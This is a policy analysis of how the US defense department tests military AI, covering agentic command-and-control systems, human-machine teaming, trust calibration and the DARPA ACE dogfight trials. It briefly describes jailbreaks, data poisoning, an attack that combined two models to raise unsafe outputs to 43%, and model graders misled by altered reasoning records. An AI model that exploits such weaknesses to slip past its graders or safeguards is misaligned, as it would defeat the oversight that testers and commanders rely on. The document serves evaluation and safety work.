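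The same act's provisions on adversarial testing mostly protect existing red teams and regulate security. Section 1507 prevents the Secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing unless the department first gives Congress a certification. Section 1512 calls for a security policy for all the department's AI that addresses data poisoning and jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. Neither section guarantees that anyone will attack a given model before it goes into use. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* still recommended that the department introduce red-teaming before deployment and tests after purchase that don't depend on the vendor.

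### What AI agents do to test evidence

All these measures rest on the assumption that the department can learn from repeated tests how a system will behave in the field. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They screened 26 documents, mostly from the US, UK and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified what each method assumes about the system under test, and found eight assumptions that are weaker for AI agents, which are models with tools, memory and software that lets them pursue a goal over many steps.

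| What testers assume | Why an agent is different |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behavior into classes and sample each one | It works out new actions from its goals |
| They know the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections to tools and platforms are fixed | It can gain tools and subagents after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent | Each step depends on earlier steps, and memory can carry over |
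| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory can change its behavior without a new software version |
| The objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as conditions change |
| Tests of the parts help predict the whole | Agents send each other instructions that nobody specified beforehand |
| A person can supervise it | It may act too fast, or too opaquely, for anyone to step in |

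The figure of 299 assumes that trials are independent. If the steps of a 20-step task were independent, an agent that completed each one correctly 99% of the time would finish the whole task without an error only about 82% of the time. In practice, an early mistake changes the agent's later inputs and actions, so this calculation may be badly off. Testers have to judge whole runs, including the steps the agent took, and start each run from the same memory if they want the runs to be comparable.

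Memory is the hardest problem for continuous testing. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. When one watch officer relieves another, the agent passes on its earlier inferences mixed in with observations. Over weeks these inferences alter its behavior, although its software version hasn't changed since it passed its tests. Regression testing normally follows a declared release, so nothing prompts a new test. Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap. It requires the services to watch for changes in a weapon's design or environment, and it isn't obvious that accumulated memory counts as either.

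Testing the parts separately can also mislead. The study cites a 2024 experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time using either of two models alone, but 43% of the time by combining them. Although the experiment didn't involve a command system, it is a good reason to attack both the assembled product and its components during testing.

Automation helps less here than it does for image classifiers. Someone has to decide whether each long run was acceptable, and the inexpensive option is to have another language model grade it. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, altering an agent's recorded reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider such graders better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

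They conclude that the published methods can't support a broad claim that an agent is reliable. Narrower claims are possible if the methods for them mature. A tester might show that an agent works in one advisory role with a stated set of data sources, or measure how much its answers vary from run to run. A separate program could check each dangerous action against fixed rules and block any that breaks them.

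Some of the evidence would have to come from observing the agent in use. For example, the department could keep a frozen copy of the certified agent, run it on a sample of live inputs from time to time, and see how far the working version has drifted from it. Approval would have an expiry condition, and someone would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

This strongly supports the WestExec report's proposal to keep testing after fielding, and supports going further, because testing after every update would miss changes that happen between updates. It gives much less support to the report's larger promise that better testing would give commanders grounds for trusting a system. With agents, more tests of the established kind may produce many results and still leave a commander with little idea of how the system will behave next month. Testing can justify trust in a system only for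 a particular job, under stated conditions, and for a limited time.

The study has weaknesses of its own. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, without running operational tests. They relied on public documents, so they may have missed classified work or informal practices that already meet part of the need. Many of the remedies they discuss come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The argument about memory still seems sound, because it follows from how such agents work.

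### Agent Network

The department is already developing a system of this type. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues report that the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding in its announcement.

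That promise covers the same span as the WestExec proposal, but the binding rules barely define it. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that only advises a commander. Manual 5000.101, as issued, excludes generative AI, which agents of this kind usually run on. The assessment framework that Section 1533 requires isn't due until June 2027.

Testers could still make the promise specific by starting with one headquarters and a fixed list of data feeds, and claiming that at least 99% of the options the agents offer there rest on current observations. Supporting that claim at 95% confidence would take 299 separate scenarios without a failure, each starting from the same memory. Once the agents were in service, the testers could regularly compare them with a frozen copy, and a named official could suspend their use if the two differed too much. The department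 may have classified plans that go at least this far. Richard and colleagues do not judge whether any particular system's testing is adequate.

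## The proposal to test people and machines as teams

Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz also wanted the department to test people and machines as teams. Software that advises a person is worth having only if the person does better with it than without it, and testing the software alone can't show that. Crews have always taken part in operational tests, but machines designed to act as partners were new. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021), such teams had never gone through test and evaluation. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (2024), Helmer, Boardman and colleagues still found extensive discussion of testing algorithms and much less of testing teams.

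### How a good model can make a poor team

Suppose a classifier labels vehicles as hostile or friendly and gets 95% of them right, and an operator can overrule it. In 1,000 cases the classifier makes 50 mistakes, and all of them stand if the operator accepts every label. An operator who catches 80% of the mistakes but wrongly overrules 2% of the correct labels misses 10 mistakes and adds 19 new ones, so the team makes 29. With a more suspicious operator, who catches just as many mistakes but overrules 20% of the correct labels, the team makes 200.

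The problem remains even with a better model. If the classifier improves to 99%, it makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases. The first operator, with the same habits as before, misses two of those and adds about 20 new ones, so the team makes more than twice as many mistakes as the classifier would alone.

Real operators often trust automation too much. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes an experiment with 25 pilots in a flight simulator. An automated alert falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine readings stayed normal, and every pilot shut the engine down. That was partly sensible, because the simulated aircraft, a Boeing 747, can fly on after losing an engine but may not survive a fire. The pilots had less excuse for missing 55% of the errors that the automation didn't flag, such as a wrongly loaded altitude. The more experienced pilots were less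 likely to notice these errors.

The same problem had lethal results with the army's Patriot air defense system. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Konaev and colleagues recount that the system misidentified the F/A-18 as a missile and an officer ordered the crews to bring their launchers to "ready". Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired a few seconds later. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, argue that the crews had the time and the means to check what they were shooting at, but had been trained to trust the system. Patriot used an older kind of automation than machine learning, but the case is still relevant because the fault lay partly in what the crews expected of the machine.

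Other users rely on software too little. Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer human forecasts even when algorithms forecast better. Users also tend to begin with high expectations, and after seeing an error they judge the software less reliable than it is.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Razin, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Alexander, of the operational test office, distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which complicates the idea in the report's title that testing can build trust. Trust is a person's state of mind. Somebody who trusts a system gives it power over some of their goals because they believe they couldn't do better alone. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how much trust it deserves. It varies with the task, the surroundings and the level of risk, so a system can be trustworthy for planning a supply route but untrustworthy for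 choosing a target.

Test results are direct evidence of a system's trustworthiness. For example, they support a claim about a classifier's error rate in the tested conditions, whoever reads them. They affect trust less directly, because a commander may never see them, and the commander's attitude also depends on past experience, training, the product's reputation and the stress of the moment. Even people who have seen a system fail don't always act on it. Razin and Alexander cite research on simulated emergencies in which people followed a robot out of a building after watching it make mistakes that could have killed someone.

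When a system is poor, a good test should make commanders trust it less. Razin and Alexander therefore want testers to aim for calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches how reliable the system is. They point out that vendors have an interest in maximizing trust, so testers need to measure both trust and trustworthiness. By this standard, the report's title is too simple, and so is CSET's summary, which calls robust testing crucial to "increasing trust".

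Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz have a good reply, which is that trust needs evidence to be warranted. A commander who trusts an untested system may be right, but only by luck, and won't know when to stop trusting it. Few commanders can judge a neural network for themselves, so most have to rely on testers, much as airline passengers rely on inspectors. The same CSET summary lists deploying "trustworthy" systems as an aim, so Flournoy and her colleagues were not asking for trust regardless of merit.

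The reply works only if the evidence reaches the people who use the system. Razin and Alexander suggest that testers establish the system's limits, instructors teach those limits to operators, and operators start with small or low-risk tasks. Operators then get a usable instruction, such as "check every label yourself in snow", instead of a table of error rates.

Operators also learn from using a system, so a long test can change how much they trust it. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed more than 200 hours of flight tests from 2021 to 2023 to study how trust forms, holds or declines over time. If trust can shift during normal flights, a single questionnaire at the end of a trial will miss much of that change.

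### The AI pilot that test pilots switched off

Josh Wallin described one case in April 2025 at the launch of *Safe and Effective*, his report on military testing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had developed an AI dogfighter that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. Engineers then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could disable it and take control. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Wallin said many of the "novel behaviors" that had excited the developers in simulation led test pilots to shut the AI off and end the test.

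Wallin's description fits DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, or ACE. The program sought to "increase trust in combat autonomy" and used dogfighting as its test problem, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). That aim is close to the one in the WestExec report's title. ACE began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight companies entered AI agents in simulated knockout tournaments. It later moved to the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. DARPA (2023) announced that four organizations had flown their algorithms on it with a safety pilot aboard. One was the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where Llorens worked when he told the 2020 launch audience how hard such tests were to do safely.

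The simulations mainly measured who won. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they lacked rules against overloading the airframe. The team added these rules before the live flights. Without them, an agent can learn to win in a simulator by making turns that would break a real aircraft.

In the live tests, safety mattered as much as winning. Breaking Defense (2024), citing a DARPA video, reported that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight in its dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to an official release on DVIDS, the military's media service, the safety pilots never had to use their switch during those dogfights. Wallin was describing problems from early in the live tests, while the release covers only the later dogfights, so the two accounts need not conflict. By then the team had repeatedly revised the flight software, sometimes within a day.

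A pilot's decision to switch the AI off is a useful measure of trust because it is an action, not something the pilot said afterward. A switch-off doesn't show that the pilot was wrong, since a safety pilot's job is to stop a test when in doubt, and stopping does little harm compared with a crash. A flight without a switch-off doesn't prove that trust was well calibrated either. The software may have become safer, or the pilots may have got used to it. To find out which, testers would have to record which maneuvers alarmed the pilots and have engineers work out whether each one was dangerous.

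The distinction matters because some strange maneuvers may be good. An article in War on the Rocks argues that treating unexpected behavior as incorrect by default limits the value of such systems. An autonomous wingman might save a pilot by distracting an opponent, or it might cause a midair collision. The article recommends a manual for each type of mission, so that operators know what to allow and what they are responsible for. Without these manuals, developers may remove useful tactics to keep pilots comfortable.

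### Advice on operators and explanations

Wallin's main lesson was to involve operators much earlier. CNAS recommends that the services embed them with developers near the start of a program, when design changes are cheapest. It also recommends that program offices keep revising their performance measures with testers and operators, because a technical score may not reflect performance on a mission. Flournoy co-founded CNAS and was on its board in 2020, so the two reports come from overlapping professional networks.

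A drawback of early involvement is that operators who spend a year with developers learn how the system behaves and no longer resemble the crews who will be using it for the first time. Konaev and colleagues warn that trust built in one team may not carry over to new members. Programs would therefore need fresh crews for the later tests.

CNAS also asks developers to emphasize explainability for operators early on. In the dogfights, for example, a display might have shown the safety pilot what the AI was about to do and why. But explanations don't reliably improve trust. Razin and Alexander report that they can add to an operator's workload and cause confusion, and that many users take the mere presence of an explanation as a reason to trust the system. In army-related studies that Konaev and colleagues describe, people understood a simulated robotic mule best when it displayed its intent,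 its logic and the likely outcome. When the mule made errors, people trusted it less, and the displays didn't reduce that loss of trust. Explanations help people predict a system, but a program still has to test them on operators, as it would any other component.

The department's guidance has moved in the same direction. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the February guidebook, calls testing in areas such as calibrated trust and human-machine teaming "critical to avoid costly rework". Because the guidebook covers developmental testing, this work would come well before the operational tests in which crews traditionally gave their views. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), from September, says the department's models and measures of teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature", so programs still have no settled way to do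 the team testing they are advised to do.

Neither guidebook requires programs to follow this advice, and the CNAS recommendations come from outside the government. The law does require initial operational testing, which ensures that users take part, but at a stage when changes are expensive. That requirement doesn't by itself make programs check whether the crews' trust matches the system's reliability.

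### What a team test measures

A model test measures how often the software is right. A team test also has to measure how often the operator catches the software's mistakes, how often the operator overrules it when it is right, and how long the team takes. Singh (2025), in *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems*, compared several ways of combining human and AI judgments in a task involving improvised bombs. Changing only the human's part altered the results significantly, although the AI's technical performance stayed the same. In one arrangement, a threshold fell with each correct AI decision, to represent growing trust, and rose by 20% after an encounter with a bomb. Real soldiers won't follow a rule this neat, which is a reason to include them in the tests.

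Testers can ask operators about their trust in a system as well as watch what they do. A short questionnaire suits a busy task, while a longer one can show why an operator trusts the system. Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with behavioral or physiological measures, because a survey captures only what people are aware of. Researchers have proposed more than 60 trust surveys of widely varying quality, so high trust scores from two programs may not mean the same thing.

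Good models are also hard to test with operators because they rarely make mistakes for operators to catch. A classifier that is 99% accurate makes about three mistakes in 300 trials, far too few to estimate what share of mistakes an operator would notice. Testers could plant extra mistakes, but an operator who sees a mistake in one of every four cases will become suspicious, and the test will then measure alertness that won't last in the field. Long sessions with rare planted mistakes are more realistic but take up far more of the crews' time. Simulators can reduce the expense of testing. Razin and Alexander think even a crude simulation of the physical surroundings may be adequate for evaluating how people and AI work together.

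The test also has to be as demanding as the job. According to Konaev and colleagues, users over-rely on automation more often when they are busy, and automation can make them busier. In a partly unmanned army convoy, for example, fewer soldiers are at risk, but those who remain have more to watch and decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that over-reliance is most intense in the conditions that make autonomy necessary, such as fast decisions and lost communications. An operator who performs well in a quiet room may not do so in those conditions. Nobody can overrule a weapon once it has lost its link to the operator, so the test has to cover the human decision whether to launch it.
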